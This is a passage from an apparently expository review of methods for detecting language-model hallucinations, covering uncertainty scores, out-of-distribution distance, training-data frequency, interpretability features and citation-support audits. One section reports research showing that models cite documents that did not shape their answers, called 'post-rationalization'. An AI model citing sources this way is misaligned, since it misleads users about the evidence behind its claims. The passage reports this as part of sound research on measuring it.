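The paper also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 said the two should be distinguished, but only four said their own work had done so. The uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, so a detector can look good in a combined test by flagging answers that already express doubt.

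### Two meanings of "confabulation"

OATML uses "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses it for errors that persist under every wording. Both uses are current, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* follows OATML's. So a claim that a method "detects confabulations" could mean that it detects the errors resampling catches best, or some that resampling can't catch at all.

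The two meanings overlap, because a model can be wrong every time without repeating the same answer. A model that invents a new birthday for Agnes Thorley every time, whatever the wording, confabulates in both senses. A model that always gives the same wrong birthday confabulates only in the newer sense, and one that gives the right date on some samples and a wrong date on others confabulates only in OATML's sense.

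Self-consistent errors don't match either meaning exactly. Tan and colleagues never reworded their questions, so some of the errors they counted might have disappeared under another phrasing.

### Where repeated errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later training, but they tested neither explanation. Misconceptions in the data could explain errors such as the Great Wall myth.

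There is now direct evidence for the second. Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into an assistant by training it further on instructions and on people's preferences between answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Each base model gave 38 to 104 wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The tuned versions each gave 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

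The tuned models also gave more correct answers with that level of confidence, so the ratio alone exaggerates the damage. But errors still rose from about 3–4% to about 10–26% of highly confident answers. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions behind these errors, the tuned models repeated 68.4% of their errors unchanged. Removing the chat formatting from the prompts reduced the problem, but in the three models tested this way, the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base versions.

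Huang and colleagues trace part of the effect to direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The training objective keeps improving as the gap between the probabilities of the two answers widens, so training keeps pushing them apart even when the model has no information about which answer is true. Capping the gap helped mainly in longer training runs, reducing confident errors in Mistral-7B by 35% after eight passes through the training data but by only 2% after one.

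Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. This is hard to reconcile with OATML's average of 0.79, which came entirely from chat and instruction-tuned models. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues resampled errors selected for high confidence. Their figure is good evidence that semantic entropy fails on such errors, but weaker evidence that it fails on tuned models in general.

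*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found a similar loss of variety. On 40% of TruthfulQA questions, ten samples from a tuned model all had the same meaning, compared with 1% for the base version of Qwen3-14B. The 40% depends on how a program groups the answers, and rises to 79% with a looser measure of similarity. Any sampling-based score is the same for all the affected questions, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. The token probabilities of a single answer were still slightly informative, with an AUROC of 0.60.

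Misleading input can also produce stable errors. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. A brightly colored background object can lead such a model to make the same mistake about the foreground in sample after sample. Semantic entropy rose quickly when they blurred the pictures, but much less when they mixed in a misleading background. They therefore crop the picture to the relevant objects and measure how much the answers change.

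In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes. The relationship remained after accounting for the models' benchmark scores.

### Agreement between different models

When a model repeats the same error every time, a second model might reveal it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first one's answer and measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the words. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* looked at the 5% of answers that varied least within a single model and found that disagreement between models was still higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

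This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and with a correlation of 0.26, 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving each model so that it accepts only 15% brings the figure down to 6.8%. In this example, better models help more than more varied ones.

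Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models from five families. In one set of tests using probes, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly. Probes produced less false agreement than the models' written answers, 9.1% against 13.3%, but only because the probes were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated.

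They also propose a check that needs no answer key. A program gives each model a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But a model that has thoroughly learned the Great Wall myth will accept that the wall is visible and reject that it is not, so the check finds no contradiction.

Other studies from 2026 found that models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models each had an 80% chance of being right and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar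 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

The 87% is compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. The Colombian figure counts only models that were wrong, and those models had few wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which the first model made a self-consistent error, including those that the second model answered correctly. If the second model had been wrong on 11% of all these questions and had given the first model's wrong answer in 87% of those cases, the overlap would have been 9.6%.

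Models from different companies share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of that correlation doesn't come from shared mistakes, since two forecasters who both reasonably give an event a 70% chance will have the same error if it doesn't happen. But this affects human forecasters as well, so it can't easily explain the whole difference. In a smaller check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, though only for the two smaller tiers of Claude.

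Shared training data is a likely reason, though none of these studies isolates its effect. *DECK* (2026) classifies hallucinations by how consistent and how confident they are. It warns that a model used as a judge can share the misconceptions of the model it checks if both were trained on the same data.

Disagreement between models can also mislead. If one model learned Agnes Thorley's birthday from the only page that gives it, and a second model was never trained on that page, the second may well give a different date. A check based on agreement would then flag the correct birthday, but would pass a Great Wall myth that both models had learned.

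## Distance from the training data

Comparing answers doesn't account for what the model was trained on. A model trained on thousands of pages about a subject is more likely to be right about it than a model trained on none, so researchers have also tried to measure how far a question or an answer is from the training data. This work developed from out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs unlike the data a program was trained on and began with programs that sort inputs into fixed categories.

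### Unfamiliar inputs to a classifier

A classifier for handwritten digits has to divide its probability among ten digits, even when the picture shows a letter or a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether the probabilities still give such pictures away. Their score was the probability of the top category, called the maximum softmax probability:

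$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x).$$

A digit classifier given random noise assigned its top-ranked digit an average probability of 91%, which is far too high for noise. Real digits usually got even higher probabilities, so the score still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The score was worse at separating out new inputs that resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blog posts.

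Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked at the network's activations instead of its output. The activations for each training picture form a point in a space with many dimensions. Lee and colleagues computed the mean $\mu$ of each category's points and a matrix $\Sigma$ describing how the points spread around their means. They then measured how far a new point $z$ lay from the nearest category by the (squared) Mahalanobis distance:

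$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

Unlike ordinary distance, this takes the shape of the cloud of points into account. Suppose the two dimensions are height and weight, in units where both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9:

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A tall, heavy person at (2, 2) and a tall, light person at (2, −2) are equally far from the mean by ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80. If the data are normally distributed, 95% of points have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 6, so only the second person stands out.

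Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of animals and vehicles, and showed it photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the maximum softmax probability flagged 32% of the house numbers as unfamiliar and the Mahalanobis distance flagged 55%. Combining distances from several layers and slightly adjusting each picture before scoring it raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96%.

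The Mahalanobis distance works best when the points form a single rounded cloud. If they form a ring, the empty middle of the ring has a distance of zero. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids assumptions about shape by measuring the distance to the $k$-th nearest training point:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

With $k$ above 1, a single stray training example can't make its whole neighborhood look familiar.

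For text, it may seem simpler to train a language model on the familiar material and flag anything to which it gives a low probability. But as Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, point out, such models can give unfamiliar inputs high probabilities. One remedy is a likelihood ratio, which compares the model with a more general one:

$$\log p_{\text{domain}}(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x).$$

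Suppose a model trained on contracts assigns a log-probability of −80 to a contract clause and −10 to the greeting "Good morning". The greeting looks more like a contract if we compare only these raw probabilities. If a general model assigns them −120 and −6, the log ratios between the two models are +40 for the clause and −4 for the greeting, which correctly ranks the clause as more like a contract.

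### Deciding when to withhold a summary

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied these methods to programs that write text. They trained a model to summarize BBC news articles and then gave it other material. A common failure was to summarize CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model on average per token, is the obvious warning sign. Ren and colleagues compared it with a distance computed from the model's activations. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a summary, computed the Mahalanobis distance to summaries of BBC articles, and subtracted the distance to a background set made by running the model on general web pages. A positive result means the summary looks more like the background than like the training domain.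 The table gives each score's AUROC for distinguishing other material from BBC articles.

| Material to summarize | Perplexity | Relative distance of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model tended to be more confident on them than on the BBC articles it had been trained to summarize.

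Detecting text unlike the training data is only useful if models summarize it worse. Ren and colleagues therefore had people rate 400 summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's rank correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
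|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The combined score adds a summary's percentile rank on perplexity to its percentile rank on distance. A system can then withhold the summaries with the highest totals. As Ren and colleagues increased the share withheld, they removed summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues first and kept almost all the summaries of news articles until the share passed 30%.

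I find the 0.053 the most informative number here. Distance was almost useless for picking out bad summaries of BBC articles. It may do better across all four collections largely because it reflects which collection a text belongs to, and the model summarized some kinds of text worse than others.

Text labeled "foreign" can still resemble the training data. In a parallel experiment on English-to-French translation, relative distance had an AUROC of 0.389 for telling legal texts from ordinary test sentences, which means the legal texts tended to score as more familiar. They shared a lot of vocabulary with the training data, and the model translated them well.

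Later results also suggest some caution about the size of these numbers. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated the summarization test and got a similar figure, 0.417, for perplexity on CNN and Daily Mail articles. But the Mahalanobis distance of the summaries, without the background correction, scored 0.627, compared with the 0.944 Ren and colleagues had reported. The two teams fitted the distance to different amounts of data, which may explain the gap.

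Hofmann and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to averaging. Suppose every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so no measure of distance between averages can separate the two kinds. Their method learns which tokens to weight, and it scored 0.935 on the same summaries.

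### What changes with general-purpose models

Ren and colleagues knew which articles their summarizer was trained on, but outsiders rarely know this about a modern chatbot. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) note in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that training collections are often proprietary, and that even an open one is too large for computing the statistics needed to measure distance from it. A small sample would be biased because the data are so varied.

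It is also hard to find anything that is clearly outside the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a toy model trained only on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers then add typos and can be confident that the model has never seen any, which they couldn't be with a model trained on the web. Even for a specific text, it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that language is repetitive, so a model may predict a new text as easily as one it was trained on.

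Training in several stages makes "in distribution" ambiguous as well. A question could resemble the web text a chatbot first learned from but be unlike anything in its later training. Hofmann and colleagues list this ambiguity among the obstacles to using their method on large language models. According to Ganguly and colleagues, training for a particular task can also break up the clusters that different subjects form in a model's activations, and unfamiliar inputs that fall in the gaps can then be harder to detect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a language model's task includes goals and ways of interacting, so the model can fail when these change even if the question's text is familiar.

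Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, let the company deploying a model decide what counts as in distribution, instead of defining it by the training data. A bank, for example, might want its assistant to answer only questions about banking. Their detector learns from in-scope texts how activity usually passes from one layer to the next, and flags unusual patterns. This is a sensible way to turn away off-topic requests, such as one for a recipe, but it doesn't show whether the assistant's answer about an overdraft is supported.

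A score computed from the question alone is the same for every answer, so it can't tell a true answer from a false one. "When was Agnes Thorley born?" is worded like any other question about a birth date, whether or not the model retained the date. Hofmann and colleagues also distinguish flagging inputs outside the training distribution from predicting which prompts a model is unlikely to answer truthfully.

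Liu and colleagues keep the formulas from out-of-distribution detection but do without the training data. One of their scores measures how far the activations $z$ behind a token would have to move before a different token came out on top. For a rival token $c$ this distance is at least

$$D(z,c) = \frac{s_{\hat c} - s_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert},$$

where $s_{\hat c}$ and $s_c$ are the raw scores of the top token and the rival, and $w_{\hat c}$ and $w_c$ are the weights the model uses to compute them. They divide $D$ by the distance from $z$ to the mean of the training activations, then average over the leading rivals and over all the tokens of the answer. Because they can't compute that mean, they substitute the point at which the model's scores for all tokens would be as equal as possible. In Llama-3.2-3B, this point is simply zero.

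On two models and three sets of reasoning questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for semantic entropy with three samples. It needs only one answer and adds almost no computation. Liu and colleagues say the advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long. Without the training mean, though, the score measures how decisively a model chooses its words, so it is closer to a confidence score than to a distance from evidence.

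### How often a fact occurs

A more direct approach is to count how often the training data mention a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues used a program to identify the people, places and things named in several open training collections. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and the correct answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and over 55% of questions with around 10,000.

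People did no worse on questions about rare facts, and if anything did better, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell, which is good evidence that the documents themselves matter.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much of the subject the data miss, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided that it always answers and is reasonably calibrated. This result applies to birthdays as a group, so it doesn't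 show that a model will get a particular person's birthday wrong because it appears only once.

The count is also biased, because two names can often appear together without having the relation in question. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), Kang and Choi found that models tend to favor words that often appear alongside the subject, even when another word is the right answer. A model might name Toronto as the capital of Canada for this reason. A detector that relies on frequent co-occurrence would then approve these errors.

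Counting requires the training text, but in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated the counts from a model's activations. They studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital, where a single simple formula can sometimes turn a model's representation of any country into that of its capital. They found that such formulas reliably appear once the pairs in a relation occur together about 1,000 times in the training data of OLMo-7B, or about 2,000 times in that of GPT-J. A program trained on how well these formulas work could then predict how often a term had occurred, even for a model with different training data. This could help with models whose weights are public but whose data are secret, though it would still estimate how often names occur, including those on copied pages.

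### Matching an answer to the training text

A few developers publish everything they train on. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, and its tool *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) shows users which parts of an OLMo answer occur word for word in the training data. That data came to about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model at the time.

The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur verbatim in the training data. It keeps those made up of the least common words, so that it doesn't highlight phrases like "in the middle of the". It then retrieves documents containing each stretch and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole exchange. An index of the data lets it do this in a few seconds per answer.

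The researchers warn users not to read the matches as supporting evidence, or as proof that a document caused the answer. For example, the invented claim that the Tannery Footbridge "opened on 12 June 1908" may well match a page about a school or a cinema that opened that day. A page that debunks the Great Wall myth may contain the sentence "It is often said that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", most of which matches the myth exactly. A well-supported claim may also have no match, because the model expressed it in new words.

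A reader can find all this out by opening the matching page, so the tool is useful for checking. But the highlight alone shows only that someone has written those words before.

### Familiar names inside the model

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of familiarity in models' activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong.

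They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is called a feature and ideally corresponds to a recognizable idea. Some features were active mainly on known names and others mainly on unknown ones, across all four types.

These features affect what the model does. Artificially strengthening an "unknown" feature in a chat version of the model made it decline nearly every question, even those about known names. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about unknown people, such as a date of birth for a made-up player called Wilson Brown.

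*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of features that leads the model to decline is active by default. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group and let the model answer. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

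The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested detail. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and told the model to say so if it didn't know. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. They think the familiar name suppressed the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper by him. This is a plausible account of one error, but Anthropic says its method gives satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

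### Signals from mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the choice of experts may provide another sign of familiarity. Some layers in these models contain dozens of small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. A component called the router compares the token's activations with a learned vector for each expert, turns the similarities into probabilities and picks the experts with the highest probabilities (Li, 2025, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*). If the router spreads its probability evenly, perhaps none of the experts suits the token, which could mean that the model has little relevant knowledge.

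Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, tested this on two open models, OLMoE and Gemma 4. They recorded how evenly the router spread its probability across the experts (its entropy), whether the chosen experts produced similar outputs, and how evenly an answer drew on all the experts. They trained a classifier on these and other signals, using news questions from 2024 and 2025 and answers marked by a language model. The test questions included news from the first half of 2026 and samples from four other datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for whole answers.

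| Signal | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Similarity of the experts' outputs | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Evenness of expert use | 0.599 | 0.824 |
| All signals, trained classifier | 0.882 | 0.912 |
| HaluNet, a trained detector without routing signals | 0.851 | 0.901 |

Higher router entropy did not reliably indicate a wrong answer. It was barely informative on OLMoE, and on Gemma correct answers tended to have the higher entropy. No single routing signal worked well on both models. The full classifier did, but it beat HaluNet by only 0.01 to 0.03 and roughly tripled the time needed to generate an answer. Its main advantage is that it also scores individual tokens, with an average AUROC of about 0.75, so it can help locate the wrong part of an answer.

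Fonseca and colleagues concede in a footnote that detectors based on internal signals, like sampling methods, miss errors that a model repeats from its training data.

### An unseen sum and a famous bridge

The unseen sum 481,937,205 + 269,058,116 = 750,995,321 is fully supported, but a count of occurrences would almost certainly be zero and a search for the whole line would find nothing. Both methods would therefore flag it, and they would treat the wrong answer 750,995,421 the same way. A distance based on activations might place the sum closer to the training data, since the question resembles many other sums, but a distance computed only from the question would also be the same for both answers.

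Frequency has still mattered for arithmetic in practice. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* that models of that time were much more accurate on problems containing numbers that were common in their training data, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points. Those models had not learned addition as a fully general rule, so an unfamiliar number was a warning sign, though it isn't one for a system that passes the sum to a calculator.

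The reverse case is a famous name with an unknown detail. Suppose no surviving record names the first paying passenger to cross the Forth Bridge, and someone asks a model who it was. The question looks ordinary, the bridge appears often in the training data, and any "known name" features should be active. All of these signs favor answering, as they did for Karpathy.

Counting how often two names appear together would help if the model made up a passenger, because the invented name would never appear alongside the bridge. It would not catch the answer "the Prince of Wales", because he opened the bridge in 1890 and many pages mention the two together. To reject that answer, a system would have to read those pages and notice that they describe him opening the bridge, not buying a ticket.

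## Support from retrieved sources

Many chatbots can now retrieve pages and cite them in their answers. Because this evidence is outside the model, a second program can check the answer against it and compute a support score, which measures how fully a passage backs a claim.

### From an answer to a score

Programs that compute support scores usually split an answer into claims, find passages for each claim, check whether the passages entail it, and add up the results.

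Splitting can require rewriting. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, discuss a chatbot that replies "he was 25 years old". A judge can't check this reply until it is expanded into a statement that stands alone, such as "George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out". In their test, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), the judge then asks whether a typical reader would accept "According to P, s", where P is the set of passages and s is the statement.

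FActScore, a scoring scheme by Sewon Min and colleagues (2023), breaks a long answer into small facts and reports the share that retrieved documents support. The ALCE scheme, from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), treats each sentence as one statement and checks it only against the passages it cites.

ALCE's citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages entail. For a sentence $s_i$ with cited passages $C_i$, an entailment classifier $\phi$ reads the passages joined into one text and returns 1 or 0:

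$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(C_i, s_i).$$

A sentence without citations scores 0. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation counts if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations still support the sentence without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C_i\setminus\{c\},\, s_i)=1.$$

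Suppose a search returns three short passages, written for this example:

- A: The Prince of Wales opened the Forth Bridge on 4 March 1890.
- B: Trains carry passengers across the Forth Bridge between Edinburgh and Fife.
- C: John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge, and work began in 1882.

The model then writes four sentences, the last of which it makes up.

| Sentence | Cites | Support | Recall | Citations that count |
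|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890. | A | Full | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2. It opened less than ten years after work began. | A, C | Full, from both together | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 3. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it, and more than 4,000 men built it. | C | Partial | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 4. The first person to buy a ticket was a merchant from Dundee. | B | None | 0 | 0 of 1 |

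Citation recall is 2/4, or 0.50, and citation precision is 3/5, or 0.60. Sentence 2 needs both of its cited passages for support, so both citations count. If sentence 1 also cited B, that citation would be irrelevant, so precision would drop to 3/6 and recall would stay the same.

Sentence 3 scores 0 although the passage fully supports its first half. A FActScore-style program would split it into a claim about the designers and a claim about the workforce, so three of the answer's five claims would be supported, for a score of 0.60. If the program also made a separate claim for each designer, four of six would be supported, for a score of 0.67. The answer and the evidence are the same in each case, so scores from programs that split answers differently aren't comparable.

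ALCE's precision does not always credit partial support, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a fourth passage, D, gave both the designers and the size of the workforce, and sentence 3 cited C and D. Passage C would count as irrelevant because D supports the whole sentence on its own, even though C confirms half of it.

A system that copies out the top search result and cites it gets nearly perfect citation scores even when the answer is useless, so Gao and colleagues also measure fluency and whether the answer covers what the question asked. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the 2023 version of ChatGPT had a citation recall of 74% when it wrote its answers from five retrieved passages. When it answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, recall was 27%. That model is long out of date, but the gap shows how hard it can be to find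 a source for a sentence written without one.

### Relevance, support and truth

Sentence 4 cites a page about passengers on the right bridge. The page is relevant, but it does nothing to support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured relevance and support separately for 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. A program checked whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts. These are the results for seven of the models:

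| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who follows a link and finds a page on the right subject has therefore learned little about whether the page backs the claim. The scoring in the last column may be somewhat too strict, though. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, but the citation may have been for the last one only. The judge also failed any claim for which its verdict was uncertain.

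A claim can score high on support and still be false, because its source can be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of AIS and suggest measuring source quality separately.

*Sufficient Context*, by Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), introduces a test of whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question definitively. A context is sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it, even if that answer is wrong. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because it could mean Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Contradictory or inconclusive passages are insufficient. Unlike an entailment check, the test doesn't need a proposed answer, so a system can run it before the model writes anything.

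They used this test to see how models respond when the context is insufficient. The models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. Some of these answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses on questions with only two options. More worryingly, retrieval made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is expected, since retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

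Models sometimes answer correctly even when the retrieved context is insufficient, so refusing all such questions would lose correct answers. Joren and colleagues decided which questions a model should answer by combining its confidence with a label for whether the context was sufficient. The share of answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

### Whether the model used the source

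A citation can support a true statement and still misrepresent where the statement came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" without using the retrieved documents and then cite whichever one contains the word, which they call "post-rationalization".

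To test for it, they had Command R+, a model trained to write answers with citations, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They took short statements for which it had cited a source, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added them without context to other documents, and asked the questions again. In cases where the planted statement reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

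These results are good evidence that the model often chose citations by matching words. The 57% figure applies only to documents with planted text, so the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful may be different. The test also assumes that adding the text didn't change how the model arrived at its answer. Wallat and colleagues say that confirming this would require looking inside the model.

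Another approach removes a source and checks whether the answer changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes each piece of information in turn, samples four new answers, and compares them with the original. This test can miss sources that the model did use. If a model remembers the Forth Bridge's opening date and also reads it in passage A, removing A doesn't change the answer, so the test classes A as having no influence.

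Removal tests also find influence from sources the model didn't cite. In a case study in *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and its citations matched the expected ones exactly. But removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations, while removing one of the cited documents had little effect.

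Whether the model used passage A matters little to someone who only wants to check the bridge's date, because the passage supports the date either way. It matters more when the evidence is mixed, because a model that produces an answer first and then searches for a matching passage can usually find one, and may skip pages that contradict it.

### Citation audits

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran controlled tests. They split answers into claims and looked for support first in the citation right after each claim, then in the answer's other citations, then in search results that the answer never cited.

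The citation right after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in uncited search results, so the reader had no link to the evidence. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the search returned. Fabricated links, a well-known problem with early chatbots, had fallen to 1% or 2% of citations.

Other audits give a wide range of figures. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another, DRACO, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The systems and questions differed, as did the rules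 for which sentences a citation covers and whether partial support counts, so a figure such as "94% accurate citations" means little without those rules.

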